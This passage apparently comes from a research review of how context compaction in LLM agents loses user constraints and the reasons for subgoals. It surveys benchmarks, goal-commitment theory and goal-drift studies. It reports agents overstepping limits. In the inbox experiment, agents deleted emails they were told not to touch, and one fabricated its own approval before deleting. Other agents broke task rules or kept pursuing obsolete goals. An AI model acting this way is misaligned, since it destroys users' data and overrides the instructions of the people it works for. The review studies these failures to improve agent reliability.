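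Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, measured losses over successive compactions. They placed 20 project constraints, each stated once in passing, in a simulated conversation of 88 turns. They summarized the conversation, then twice simulated more work and summarized the result. The table compares their averages over five random seeds with the invented calculation.

| Compactions | Reasons kept if each compaction keeps 80% (invented) | Constraints preserved (Zahn and Chana) |
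|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 91% |
| 2 | 64% | 62% |
| 3 | 51% | 46% |
| 5 | 33% | Not measured |

The first compaction preserved 91% of the constraints, the second 68% of those that remained, and the third 74%. The loss was uneven but averaged close to the invented rate. The experiment does not show that repetition caused the loss, because the text also got much shorter, from a ninth of its original length after the first compaction to a thirty-first after the third. A single compaction to a thirty-first might have lost just as much, but Zahn and Chana did not test that on the constraints.

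Another of their results suggests some caution about the exact percentages. After they compressed 2,000 drug facts into a prose summary of about 3,000 characters, the model answered 8 of 20 questions correctly. If that rate held for all the facts, the summary would have contained 800 of them, at fewer than four characters each, which is hard to believe.

Some of the 20 constraints included reasons. One set the retry limit at 7 instead of 3 because the team had tested it after a failure. Another required PostgreSQL because the client had vetoed Redis after an incident. But Zahn and Chana scored each constraint only as correct, partial or lost, and did not score its reason separately. A summary containing "retry limit: 7" might have counted as correct even if it left out the reason. The experiment therefore supports compounding for constraints, but compounding for reasons is still a conjecture.

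Zahn and Chana also claim that an agent that loses an unusual choice reverts to the ordinary default. They chose constraints that differ from common practice, so an agent that has forgotten the limit of 7 would probably set 3. This is plausible, but they report no count of what the model chose afterwards. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, also describes repeated summaries drifting towards a "sanitized, generic version of history", but it gives an illustration rather than a measurement. An agent that loses the reason for a subgoal might fall back on a different default, which is to finish the subgoal because it is still on the task list.

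### Choosing what to keep before the question arrives

A compactor has to select what to keep before anyone knows what the agent will need. *KVMem* (2026) explains that this causes errors because compaction discards information, so two different histories can produce the same summary. The line "next: finish the tax-rate cache" could come from a history where the cache was meant to save time or one where it was meant to cover outages. If the tax service later speeds up, the agent should stop work on the cache only in the first case. The agent has the same text in both cases, so any fixed response is wrong in one of them.

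Tirmazi and colleagues treat this problem as a question of how much space a summary needs. In their model, a compactor reduces the history to a message of at most B bits. The agent then receives a question and must answer it from the message alone. They prove that the smallest B that keeps the error below a given level equals the one-way communication complexity, which is the fewest bits that a person with the history must send to a person with the question so that the second person can answer it. Known results about communication complexity therefore apply to summaries. For example, if an agent must be able to tell from a summary whether any given package is among a project's dependencies, the summary needs about as much space as the full list.

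They also prove that copying can require more space than writing. In their example, a summary must record exactly which of n possible items were in the history. A compactor that can write anything needs n bits, while one that can only copy items needs n log₂ n. For 1,024 items, that is 1,024 bits against 10,240. A compactor that writes has a similar advantage with reasons, although the theorem doesn't cover them. It can join the target, the measurement and the connection in one short sentence, whereas a compactor that only copies must keep every passage that contains one of them.

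The theory treats reasons like any other information, so whether they disappear before subgoals depends on which questions the compactor prepares for. In one version of the model, questions follow a known distribution and the aim is a low average error. If the agent constantly needs to know what to do next but rarely needs to know whether a subgoal is still worthwhile, a compactor that is short of space can keep the average error low by dropping reasons. In another version, the error must stay low for every possible question, however rare. The proofs cover only one compaction, and Tirmazi and colleagues leave repeated compaction as an open problem.

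Tirmazi and colleagues also tested a compactor that knew which kind of question was coming. They gave Anthropic's compaction service, running Claude Opus 4.8, a list of 15,000 web addresses and told it that later questions would only be about whether a given address was on the list. The service wrote summaries of under 2,000 characters that described the general character of the addresses. Using these summaries, the model was wrong 51–56% of the time, no better than guessing. With the full list in its context, it was wrong 2% of the time. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for such questions, would have been wrong about a third of the time at the same size as the summaries, so the summaries held much less of the needed information than their length allowed. The test covered only one service and one artificial task.

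Reasons are easier to preserve than 15,000 arbitrary addresses. The need for a reason is predictable for every plan item, and the reason itself is often short. At 20 tokens each, the reasons for 50 items would take 1,000 tokens, a twentieth of the recent conversation that Pi copies unchanged. Lack of space is therefore a poor explanation for omitting them from a plan of that size.

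## How much do summaries lose, and has the loss of reasons been measured?

No study appears to have reported what share of the reasons for subgoals the context still states after compaction. Researchers have measured retention of users' instructions and of the facts an agent needs to finish a task. Their results range from almost complete retention to almost none, depending on the compactor, the kind of information and its position in the history. These results make it likely that compaction sometimes loses reasons, but they don't establish how often.

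### Rules on ProgramBench

ProgramBench gives an agent a program that it can run but not read, and the program's documentation. The agent must write new source code that behaves the same way. The task message sets three rules: don't copy the original into the submission, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation rather than a wrapper around the old program. Salle and colleagues counted how many of these rules each summary still stated. The summary replaced the task message as well, so a rule stayed in the context only if the summary restated it.

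Claude Sonnet 5 checked each summary for the three rules without seeing the rest of the run, and had to count a rule as missing unless the summary stated it explicitly. One of the researchers labelled 110 of the summaries without seeing the model's labels. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.80 and 0.96 for the three rules. In 16 of the 21 disagreements, the model found a rule where the researcher did not, so the true losses are probably slightly higher than the published ones.

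On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing from the first summary of a run, 1.93 from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth. The models differed widely:

| Model | Summaries missing all three rules | Summaries missing at least one | Average number missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 43% | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 25% | 90% | 1.76 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 80% | 99% | 2.73 |

Part of the rise over a run comes from the mix of models. GPT-5.3-Codex loses the most rules and compacts most often, while Claude Opus 4.6 compacts least, so few Claude runs can have reached a thirtieth compaction. The average at that point (2.65) is close to the overall average for GPT-5.3-Codex (2.73). The combined average would therefore rise during a run even if no model's summaries got worse.

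The mix of models is unlikely to explain all of the growth, though. Suppose each model wrote a third of the first summaries, and Claude's were missing an average of 0.51 rules, the same as its average over all compactions. For the combined figure to be 0.92, the two GPT models would have to average about 1.1 missing rules at the first compaction. This fits the curves that Salle and colleagues plotted for each model, where both GPT models start above one. The two GPT models averaged 1.76 and 2.73 missing rules over all compactions, well above 1.1, so their losses must have grown. The mix could explain all of the growth only if Claude wrote more than two-thirds of the first summaries, which is unlikely because the study planned the same number of runs for every model.

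Agents rarely broke rules that the summaries had omitted. In 60 runs with no violation before the first compaction, Salle and colleagues checked whether the agent broke each rule between one compaction and the next. It did so in 0.6% of cases where the summary omitted the rule (23 of 3,940) and 0.3% of cases where the summary included it (3 of 1,040). With so few violations, the difference could be due to chance. For Claude Opus 4.6, compaction can't be the usual cause of violations, because in 10 of the 12 runs with a violation, the agent broke a rule before any compaction.

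### Instructions in real coding sessions

Because a benchmark's rules may not resemble what people ask of an agent at work, Salle and colleagues also took 44 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions between users and coding agents. A model extracted 269 constraints that the users had stated and that still applied when the scaffold compacted the history. A judge model then checked the next summary for each one.

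The summaries preserved 81% of the instructions. They lost 6.2% of feature requirements, which describe something to build, but 35.9% of process instructions, such as an order to pause for review between phases, and 36.8% of scope exclusions, such as an order to leave a file alone. The exact rate for process instructions is uncertain because there were only 39 of them, of which 14 were lost.

The human check of 110 summaries did not cover these sessions. Instead, Salle and colleagues repeated the scoring with GPT-5.6 Sol, a judge model from another company. The overall loss rose from 19% to 24.5%, and process instructions and scope exclusions switched places in the ranking. Feature requirements survived best by a wide margin with both judges.

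Of the 48 constraints that the summaries omitted, 24 never came up again in the session, so losing them made no difference. Agents violated 7 of the other 24 (29%), compared with 19% of the preserved constraints that came up again. This difference could also be due to chance.

### Retention in CONPACT

Wang and colleagues tested side constraints under more controlled conditions, with a suite they call CONPACT. Salle and colleagues use an earlier name for it, COMPINT, and an online summary, *Lost in Compaction*, uses both names.

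Wang and colleagues wrote 15 constraints, three for each of five types: what the agent may do, what information it may reveal, how it does its work, which of several equally good options it picks, and how it formats its replies. Examples include "Use metric, not imperial" and "always do a web search before answering". They inserted each constraint into 50 histories of about 100,000 tokens in each of three scenarios, which gives 750 cases per scenario for most compactors. In the standard version, the constraint came at the end of the user's first message. GPT-5.4 judged whether the compacted context still stated the constraint, and agreed with a human annotator on all 50 cases that both labelled.

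Average retention was 17%. This is the plain average of the 24 figures below, which run from 0% to 98%.

| Compactor | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the five latest turns | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LLMLingua-2, which deletes individual tokens | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-4, Anthropic's prompt | 12.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3, Anthropic's prompt | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
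| gpt-oss, Pi's prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi's prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

GPT-5.4-mini averages about 50% and the others about 6%, so the overall 17% depends heavily on how many weak compactors the suite includes. GPT-5.4-mini's test was also harder, with histories of 220,000 tokens, although it had only 300 cases per scenario.

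Pi's prompt has a section for constraints and preferences, which Anthropic's lacks. With both gpt-oss and GPT-5.4-mini, Pi's prompt retained more constraints than Anthropic's in the tool-use and research scenarios but fewer in chat. The chat histories are somewhat artificial because Wang and colleagues made each one by joining about 128 separate conversations on related topics. A compactor might reasonably treat an instruction from the first conversation as expired. The 100,000-token research histories are each a single continuous session, so that explanation doesn't apply to them, yet the open-weight models retained at most 19.6% of their constraints.

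Wang and colleagues also collected 126 constraints that people had written in GitHub issues, along with the sessions in which coding agents worked on those issues. No compactor retained more than 28.6% of the constraints, compared with 81% in SWE-chat, or 64% for process instructions alone. Differences between the compactors probably explain much of the gap. The SWE-chat summaries came from Claude Code, whereas Wang and colleagues used smaller or older open-weight models whose summaries were mostly a few hundred tokens long. Nobody has run both sets of constraints through the same compactor.

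The length of the history strongly affected retention. In the tool-use scenario, retention reached about 90% for histories of 10,000 tokens and fell as they grew. The summaries stayed nearly the same length however long the history was, so at 100,000 tokens they were on average 182 times shorter than the histories they replaced.

Retention also depended on where the constraint appeared. With gpt-oss and Pi's prompt in the tool-use scenario, it was 36% for a constraint in the first user message, 57% for one in the middle and 80% for one in the latest message. These figures, from the appendix, show that later positions had an advantage for at least one compactor in this scenario, although Wang and colleagues write that the advantage does not hold there. When they halved the history, retention rose to 59% for the first message and 70% for the middle, and stayed almost the same, at 81%, for the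 latest. This fits their explanation that the effect of position comes from distance to the request for a summary.

Changing how the user worded the instruction helped less. With gpt-oss and Anthropic's prompt in the tool-use scenario, retention rose from 9.1% to 22.0% when the user began with "This is an important constraint:", to 18.5% when the user said that the instruction applied for the rest of the session, and to 24.1% with both phrases. Averaged over the scenarios, every compactor was worst at retaining instructions about how to work, which agrees with the SWE-chat result.

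To measure compliance, Wang and colleagues gave gpt-oss a choice between two responses, only one of which followed the constraint. After compaction with the open-weight and non-model compactors, it chose that response 48–61% of the time. When the constraint came directly after the compacted context, it did so 94–100% of the time. The model could therefore follow the constraints, but the compacted context usually gave it little information about them. With the full history, including the constraint, compliance was still only 59–71%. A constraint near the start of 100,000 tokens thus had a limited effect even when it was still in the context, and a preserved reason could go unused in the same way.

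### The inbox experiment

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta AI, posted that OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, had rushed through deleting her inbox even though she had told it to "confirm before acting". The assistant reportedly began deleting after the large inbox triggered compaction. An incident like this can't show whether compaction was the cause, so Wang and colleagues set up a similar, repeatable situation.

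An agent running on gpt-oss was given a mailbox of 460 emails, about 157,000 tokens. The user asked it to go through the whole inbox and suggest what to delete, adding "don't act until I tell you to". The deletion tool required no confirmation, so this instruction was the only safeguard against unapproved deletions. When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the scaffold compacted it once with Pi's prompt, which OpenClaw also uses. A scripted user then told the agent to continue, with messages such as "Keep going", but never approved a deletion.

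The agent deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions after compaction and in none before. Wang and colleagues also reran every session from the same summary, with the instruction restated in the first message after compaction. This time the agent deleted emails in 13 sessions.

The summary kept the instruction in 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%). This is much stronger evidence than the ProgramBench result that losing an instruction changes behaviour. The results plausibly differ because the inbox agent had a deletion tool and a task that gave it a reason to use it, whereas most ProgramBench agents could finish their work without taking a forbidden action.

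The 100 sessions are not all independent. Wang and colleagues ran the agent 20 times up to the point of compaction, then continued each run five times, with a different phrase each time. The zero before compaction therefore comes from 20 runs, and the 25 sessions that kept the instruction share five summaries. The experiment also had no control in which the agent worked through the rest of the inbox with its full history, so some of the increase might come from being further along in the task.

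The 13 sessions with a restated instruction show that the instruction's absence was not the only problem. In one of them, the agent itself wrote something resembling an approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time. The summary may have contributed by changing the goal. In Wang and colleagues' main example, the user had asked for suggestions, but the summary described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. An agent that reads such a summary is misinformed about what the user wants, and a reminder to wait only partly corrects this.

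### Errors in CompAct-Bench

*CompAct-Bench* measures losses by their effect on the task. It consists of 200 tasks that an agent had solved in three out of three attempts: 79 web searches, 96 coding tasks and 25 office tasks. The researchers stopped a successful run a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through. One of twelve models compacted the history to about a tenth of its length, and the original agent then resumed, limited to the number of actions the successful run had needed from that point. The agent received the original task instruction word for word, so the benchmark doesn't measure the effect of losing the user's request.

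After compaction, the agent finished 56.7% of tasks on average. With the best compactor, Claude Opus 5, it finished 62.0% of search tasks, 81.2% of coding tasks and 40.0% of office tasks. Some of the failures may be ordinary variation between runs, made worse by an action budget that left no spare actions.

Later compaction hurt searches but helped coding. Average success on searches fell from 52.9% when the history was cut at a quarter of the run to 34.6% at three-quarters, while success on coding rose from 64.0% to 86.1%. A coding agent's edits stay in its files, whereas a search agent's findings are mostly in the history. An agent's reasons are also mostly in the history, unless it writes them into a code comment or a document.

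To find out what went wrong, the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol list the information needed to continue each task, about 28 items per task, and compare the list with each compacted context. The contexts preserved 69.1% of the items, omitted 25.3% and distorted 5.6%. GPT-5.6 Sol then classified the errors in the failed runs into six kinds, and a run could have several. Some of these runs had ended early, and others had run out of actions.

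| Error in the compacted context | Runs that failed early | Runs that used up their actions |
|---|---|---|
| Omits an important fact or piece of evidence | 47.8% | 48.8% |
| Contradicts the history | 40.3% | 35.2% |
| Presents an open hypothesis as settled | 56.7% | 46.0% |
| Omits or reopens a question already settled | 0.0% | 3.6% |
| Misstates what is done and what remains | 55.2% | 44.6% |
| Changes or loses a goal or constraint | 25.4% | 24.3% |

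The researchers reviewed some of these labels by hand but give no rate of agreement. The table covers only failed runs, so it can't show how often the same errors occurred in successful runs. In the failed runs, agents repeated completed work 18.2 percentage points more often when an important fact was missing than when none was.

None of the six categories covers reasons. If a summary dropped the reason for the tax-rate cache, the missing 400 ms figure might count as an omitted fact. If it kept the figure but lost the connection to the cache, the error might not fit any category. The high rate of hypotheses presented as settled is still relevant, because reasons often contain hypotheses. "The tax service is probably what slows the checkout" could become "the tax service slows the checkout", and the agent's context would then state the reason more confidently than the evidence supports.

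### The closest attempts to measure reasons

Factory, a company that makes coding agents, came closest to measuring the loss of reasons in *Evaluating Context Compression for AI Agents* (December 2025). It questioned an agent after compaction, and some of the questions, which it calls decision probes, tested whether the reasoning behind past choices survived. GPT-5.2 graded the answers on six qualities, such as accuracy, completeness and whether the agent knew which files it had changed, but none of the six is specific to reasons. Factory reports that structured summaries preserved more of what an agent needs to continue than OpenAI's and Anthropic's compaction services did.

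Asking an agent about a past decision is a sensible way to test whether it still has the reason, but the agent may give a good answer by guessing. An agent asked why it is caching tax rates could read the reason in its summary, or it could infer that the purpose is speed because that is why people usually cache things. To find out which it did, a researcher has to inspect the context or choose reasons that are hard to guess.

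*Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) examines the parts of a summary where reasons are most likely to appear. It collects 29 compaction prompts from the official repositories of agent systems, of which 18 request the decisions made and 17 request the remaining work. It also analyses OpenClaw's summaries from three runs of each of 90 tasks. Up to 38.7% of the entries under decisions and open to-dos had no basis in a tool's output or in the previous summary. At the first compaction, the share was up to 54.9%.

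These percentages do not measure lost reasons, and preserving a reason accurately could raise them. For example, the agent concluded from its own thinking, not from a tool, that a cache would remove the wait. A summary that copied this conclusion faithfully could therefore fail the check at the first compaction, but the same sentence would pass at the second because it would be in the previous summary.

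Two other studies could have measured the loss of reasons with the material they had, but did not. Salle and colleagues asked for the reasons for technical decisions in their prompt, but scored only rules and user constraints. Zahn and Chana planted constraints, some with an explanation, but scored each constraint as a whole.

### From lost constraints to lost reasons

The loss of reasons has not been measured directly, and it is unclear how far the results for constraints apply to it. The main argument that they do apply is that an agent can continue without either its constraints or its reasons, so a compactor that keeps only what the next step needs would drop both.

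Reasons might survive less often because they mostly come from the agent, so they lack the protection that many prompts and some scaffolds give to users' instructions. On ProgramBench, many rules disappeared even though the prompt requested constraints. The SWE-chat study can't show how often the agent's own statements survived, because its instructions told the model to ignore any constraint that only the agent had stated.

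But reasons might survive compaction better, because they concern the work itself. Most of the constraints planted in CONPACT have nothing to do with the surrounding conversation. A compactor can easily miss a preference for metric units that was stated once before a long research session. The delay in the tax service is part of what the agent found and did, so a compactor that describes the cache may well mention it. Feature requirements are also closely tied to the work, and the SWE-chat summaries lost only 6.2% of them.

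It isn't clear which of these effects is larger, so neither the 17% retention in CONPACT nor the 81% in SWE-chat is a usable estimate for reasons. The differences between models are more likely to carry over to reasons. On the same task with the same prompt, GPT-5.3-Codex omitted five times as many rules as Claude Opus 4.6. A single retention rate for reasons would probably hide similar variation between models.

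### A direct test

A direct test would count the subgoals that survive compaction and check how many have lost their reasons. Researchers could start with real coding sessions and list every unfinished subgoal whose reason is stated in the history, quoting the passages that state it. They would have to leave out subgoals with no stated reason, since compaction can't remove a reason that was never stated. The list should also record whether the reason came from the user or the agent, and whether it was in a message, a tool's output or a reasoning block.

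After compaction, a judge would read the whole new context, including any recent messages and task lists that the scaffold copied. A reason missing from the summary may still be in one of those. For the tax-rate cache, the possible results would be:

| Text in the context after compaction | Result |
|---|---|
| "Finish the tax-rate cache: the checkout must take under 300 ms and waits 400 ms for the tax service" | Reason kept |
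| "Finish the tax-rate cache", with "tax service: 400 ms" in a separate list | Facts kept, connection missing |
| "Finish the tax-rate cache" | Reason missing |
| "Finish the tax-rate cache so that the shop can sell during outages" | Reason changed |
| No mention of the cache | Subgoal lost |

The main result would be the share of surviving subgoals whose reason is missing or changed:

```
share = (reason missing + reason changed) / surviving subgoals
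```

Suppose that 200 subgoals had stated reasons and 180 of those subgoals survived compaction. If 60 of the survivors had lost their reasons and 15 had acquired different ones, the share of surviving subgoals with lost or changed reasons would be 75/180, or about 42%. The calculation excludes the 20 lost subgoals because an agent can't pursue a subgoal that has disappeared. Researchers should separately report cases where the connection between a subgoal and its reason is missing, because an agent might reconnect them.

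A judge may credit a summary with a reason that it only suggests. For example, a generous judge might accept "Finish the tax-rate cache" as saying that the cache is meant to save time. One safeguard is to prepare two versions of each history that differ only in the reason. In one, the shop needs the cache because the tax service is slow, and in the other because the service keeps failing. The judge reads the compacted context and has to decide which version it came from.

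If the context gives no clue, the judge will be right half the time. Let k be the share of contexts that reveal the reason, and suppose that the judge guesses on the rest. The share of correct answers is then

```
p = k + (1 − k)/2,   so   k = 2p − 1
```

If a judge is right 80% of the time, that would imply that the reason can still be recovered from 60% of the contexts. This version needs edited histories, which are less natural than real sessions, so it works best as a check on the simpler count.

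The judge should also score users' constraints in the same contexts. This would show directly whether a compactor that loses many constraints also loses many reasons, and whether the existing figures for constraints can be used in place of the missing figures for reasons. The researchers should also follow the same runs from the first compaction to the last and report each model separately, because the mix of models changes along the ProgramBench curve and makes it harder to interpret.

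If the true share were around 30%, a test would need about 320 surviving subgoals to estimate it to within five percentage points, assuming the subgoals were independent. In practice it would need more, because subgoals from the same session share a summary. The SWE-chat study scored 269 constraints from 44 sessions, so a small team could probably make a first measurement.

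## How does an agent treat a subgoal whose reason is gone?

When compaction removes the reason for a subgoal, the damage depends on what the agent does next. It may carry on with the tax-rate cache, look for the reason, make one up, or abandon the work. Long before language models existed, philosophers and computer scientists studied when a rational agent should give up a goal, and their work identifies the decision that a missing reason affects. Experiments on recent agents show several ways that goals persist after they stop being useful, but none of these experiments removed only the reason for a goal.

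### When an agent can drop a goal

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, described an agent's commitment to a goal by the conditions under which the agent can drop it. Their basic concept is the persistent goal. An agent has a persistent goal p if it wants p to become true, believes that p is not true yet, and will not drop p until it believes either that p is true or that it never will be (*Cohen and Levesque*, an online introduction to the theory from 1994). Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, call an agent that can drop a goal only under these two conditions "fanatically committed".

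An agent can also hold a goal relative to a condition q, which may be a belief about the world or another goal. It then has a third exit, because it can drop p when it believes that q is false. In simplified notation, where B(x) means that the agent believes x:

```
persistent goal p:                 keep p until B(p) or B(never p)
persistent goal p, relative to q:  keep p until B(p) or B(never p) or B(not q)
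```

For the cache, p is "the shop has a local copy of the tax rates", and q is "the checkout must finish within 300 ms but waits 400 ms for the tax service". The agent can stop when the copy works or if it learns that the service's licence forbids storing the rates. It can also stop if the service speeds up or the shop's owner gives up the 300 ms target, since either change makes q false.

If compaction deletes q, the agent can no longer drop the goal for that last reason. It can still learn from the log that the service takes 20 ms, but it cannot conclude that q is false because it no longer knows what q was. Its commitment to the cache is now much like a fanatical one, although nobody intended that.

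Losing the reason also makes it less clear when the agent can drop the goal as finished, because the reason helps determine how much the cache must cover before p is true.

Having q in the context doesn't guarantee a good decision, though. The definition limits when an agent can drop a goal, but it never requires the agent to drop one. An agent that knows the service is fast and finishes the cache anyway still satisfies the definition. A language model also works from text and general knowledge, with no separate store of beliefs and goals for these rules to apply to, so it might guess from the 20 ms figure alone that the cache is pointless. The theory therefore identifies which decision is harder without q, but it doesn't predict what a given agent will do.

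### Why settled plans resist reconsideration

Cohen and Levesque formalized ideas from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who treated intentions as partial plans that an agent is committed to carrying out. On Bratman's account, someone who has settled on a plan does not reconsider it without a reason, because people have limited time to deliberate. They also base further plans on earlier ones, and those further plans would fail if the earlier ones kept changing.

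According to the 1994 introduction, intentions on this view give an agent problems to solve, rule out conflicting intentions, and incline it to try again after a failure. This helps an agent building the tax-rate cache to choose where to store the rates, reject an edit that would bypass the cache, and fix a failed test instead of giving up. If it stopped before each of several hundred tool calls to ask whether the shop needs a cache, it would waste a lot of tokens and might never finish.

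The same habits make an obsolete subgoal more harmful. Suppose the agent discovers that the shop's address-lookup service now also returns the tax rate, with no extra delay. The agent could use that rate and skip the cache, but this would depart from the plan. An agent that knows why the plan includes the cache can see that this is a better way to achieve the same goal, while one that has only the plan item may reject it as inconsistent with the work in progress.

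People usually remember enough of the reason to avoid this. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Yudkowsky observes that people usually don't drive to the supermarket for chocolate if they know the chocolate is gone. They don't need to reconsider the trip at every junction, because they remember what it was for and would notice news that made it pointless. Sticking to a plan is useful to an agent too, as long as it remembers the plan's purpose and can notice when that purpose no longer applies. Compaction can remove the purpose from the agent's context while leaving the agent as committed to the plan as before.

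### Four possible responses

An agent that resumes with "next: finish the tax-rate cache" and no reason has four broad options.

| Response | If the service still takes 400 ms | If the service now takes 20 ms |
|---|---|---|
| Pursue the subgoal | The shop gets a cache it needs. | The shop gets a cache it doesn't need. |
| Recover the true reason | The agent builds the cache and knows what to watch. | The agent compares the figures and stops. |
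| Supply a new reason | The agent builds a cache, possibly of the wrong kind. | The agent may continue, for example because it now thinks the cache is for outages. |
| Drop the subgoal | The checkout misses its target. | The agent stops, but only by luck. |

An agent that has lost the reason for a subgoal may keep pursuing it without one, or it may invent a new one. Both can produce identical edits, so an observer would have to read the agent's explanations to tell them apart. An invented reason may be worse than none, because the agent will then use the wrong fact to decide when to drop the subgoal. For example, if an agent added a cache because a service was slow but now believes the cache is there to cover outages, it will watch how often the service fails and ignore how fast it responds.

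A small calculation shows when it is worth looking for the reason. Let π be the probability that the reason no longer holds, V the value of the finished cache if it does hold, R the cost of the remaining work and c the cost of finding out. The expected values are:

```
continue without checking:   (1 − π)V − R
check, then decide:          (1 − π)(V − R) − c
drop without checking:       0
```

Checking is better than continuing when c, the time a check takes, is less than πR, the chance that the reason has lapsed multiplied by the work remaining. If 16 hours of work remain and the chance is 5%, πR is 48 minutes, so the agent should spend a few minutes timing the tax service again. If only 10 minutes of work remain, πR is 30 seconds and the agent may as well finish. This illustrates Bratman's point that settled plans are worth leaving alone when reconsidering them takes more effort than it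 is likely to save.

The calculation assumes that the agent notices the gap in its summary. An agent that doesn't notice won't weigh whether filling the gap is worth the effort, so it will probably pursue the subgoal by default. This is an inference from the form of the summaries, and nobody has counted how often agents give each of the four responses.

### Summaries and the decision to stop

*Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined whether agents stop when they should. It used AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent operates simulated applications through programming interfaces. The applications keep their data, so the agent can look up almost anything a summary omits. MiniMax-M3 did the tasks and wrote the summaries, using a compaction procedure adapted from OpenClaw's. The context budgets ranged from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens,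 far below the 160,000-token threshold Salle and colleagues used for their coding agents.

For each recorded run with at least one compaction, Min and colleagues went back to the final decision, just before the run ended. They then sampled the agent's next action ten times with each of three contexts: the summary, the full history, and the most recent turns that fit within the budget. At 2,000 tokens, the results were:

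| Context | Agent ended the task | Agent ended it in the required form |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | 44.6% | 37.3% |
| Full history | 66.6% | 60.6% |
| Recent turns only | 77.2% | 68.1% |

Agents working from a summary also stopped less often at 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. The gap was widest on tasks that required no answer, where the agent only had to declare that it was done. Instead, it often kept acting or added unnecessary content.

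In Cohen and Levesque's terms, these agents failed to drop a goal they had achieved, which differs from failing to notice that a reason has lapsed. The third row of the table is evidence that missing reasons were not the main cause. Agents that kept only the recent turns lost the early history, where an agent usually states its reasons, yet they stopped more often than agents with the full record.

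Min and colleagues suggest that an agent loses track of where it is in a task because the summary replaces an ordered series of actions and results with a description of past progress and future plans. The summary's format may add to the problem. Compaction prompts nearly always include an instruction to list the remaining work, and an agent that reads a list of next steps may look for something to do even when nothing is left.

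Stopping more often is not always an improvement. At the 2,000-token budget, agents that kept only recent turns completed 42.2% of tasks, compared with 72.8% for agents with summaries. Some of them may have stopped too early, but an experiment that looks only at the ends of runs couldn't detect this. At the larger budgets, keeping only recent turns did as well as summarizing or slightly better. On a different set of AppWorld tasks, however, summaries from the OpenClaw prompt did better at about 4,000 tokens (71.4% against 63.7%), so the result of that comparison depends on the tasks.

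In another experiment, Min and colleagues measured how much the latest events influence an agent once they are part of a summary. They sampled 24 next actions at each decision point and compared how often the agent chose each action with how often it chose that action given the full history. They measured the difference as total-variation distance, which is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the two sets of choices have no actions in common. For example, if an agent calls one tool 70% of the time and another 30%, and a new context changes this to 50% each, the distance is 0.2.

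The distance from full-history behaviour was 0.149 when the context held the previous summary and the new events word for word. It was 0.233 when the compactor merged those events into an updated summary, and 0.289 when the context omitted them. By these figures, summarizing the new events preserved about 40% of the effect of including them in full.

This matters for the cache even if the summary keeps the reason for it. If the scaffold compacts the history just after the agent has read that the service takes 20 ms, the summary may include the new figure, but the agent may still give it too little weight. An agent can keep pursuing a subgoal that is no longer useful because it has lost the reason for the subgoal or because it underweights the evidence against it, and the two cases would look alike to an observer.

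At each of 590 compaction points, Min and colleagues also restored the application to the same state and let the agent take up to five actions from either the uncompacted context or the summary. With the summary, the agent made 10.8 more blocked or failed actions per 100 first actions than with the uncompacted context. Exact repeats of earlier calls rose by only 3.1 per 100 on the first action, but they rose further on the second and remained higher than without compaction.

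These repeats do not clearly show that an agent is still pursuing an old subgoal. An agent that calls the same interface again may be redoing finished work, or it may be recovering a fact that the summary left out, which is often the right response. Min and colleagues caution that recent events could have less influence because the summary omits information, because it distorts the agent's progress, or because the agent makes poor use of the information that remains. They say their experiments do not fully separate these causes, and they call the study preliminary. They also use this before-and-after comparison to improve the compaction prompt.

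### Temporary goals that outlast their purpose

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective over time. Some experiments on goal drift give the agent an instrumental goal, which it should pursue only because it serves another goal, and then test whether the agent gives it up at the right time.

In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had agents manage a simulated investment fund. In their goal-switching condition, the system prompt gave the agent the goal of minimizing the emissions of the companies in its portfolio, but told it to maximize profits as an intermediate step until the fund met a target, such as managing more than $5 billion. The agent had to check the fund's size with a tool and realize for itself when to switch to minimizing emissions. By then, more than 95% of the portfolio was in the profitable, high-emission stocks.

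They scored two ways an agent can fail to switch. An agent drifts through action if it keeps buying the wrong stocks or holds back money it should invest in the right ones. It drifts through inaction if it fails to sell the wrong stocks it already has. If the wrong stocks make up 40% of its final portfolio, compared with 5% for an agent that pursued low emissions from the start, its score for inaction is 0.35.

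All four models drifted more after a longer temporary phase, and three drifted substantially. GPT-4o mini did so after only 16 trading periods. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted through action in 240 runs, and it drifted only slightly through inaction, even after 64 periods (more than 90,000 tokens). Overall, drift through inaction was more common than drift through action. After the switch, Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost entirely the right stocks but often kept the old ones, although its prompt included an instruction to sell them. The equivalent in the shop would be an agent that stops working on the cache once it is obsolete but leaves the half-built code in the checkout.

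The reason for the temporary goal was in the system prompt throughout, so the experiment can't show how agents behave when the reason is missing. It does show that having the reason in the context may not be enough, at least for these models.

Arike and colleagues looked for the cause of the drift by altering the temporary phase. When they replaced it with one long message that repeated a single token, most models drifted much less, so distance from the system prompt explains little. When they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of these replies. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour, though Arike and colleagues treat the evidence as tentative because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. An agent that copies random strings also can't call the trading tools, so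 it gets the maximum drift score even though it isn't favouring profits.

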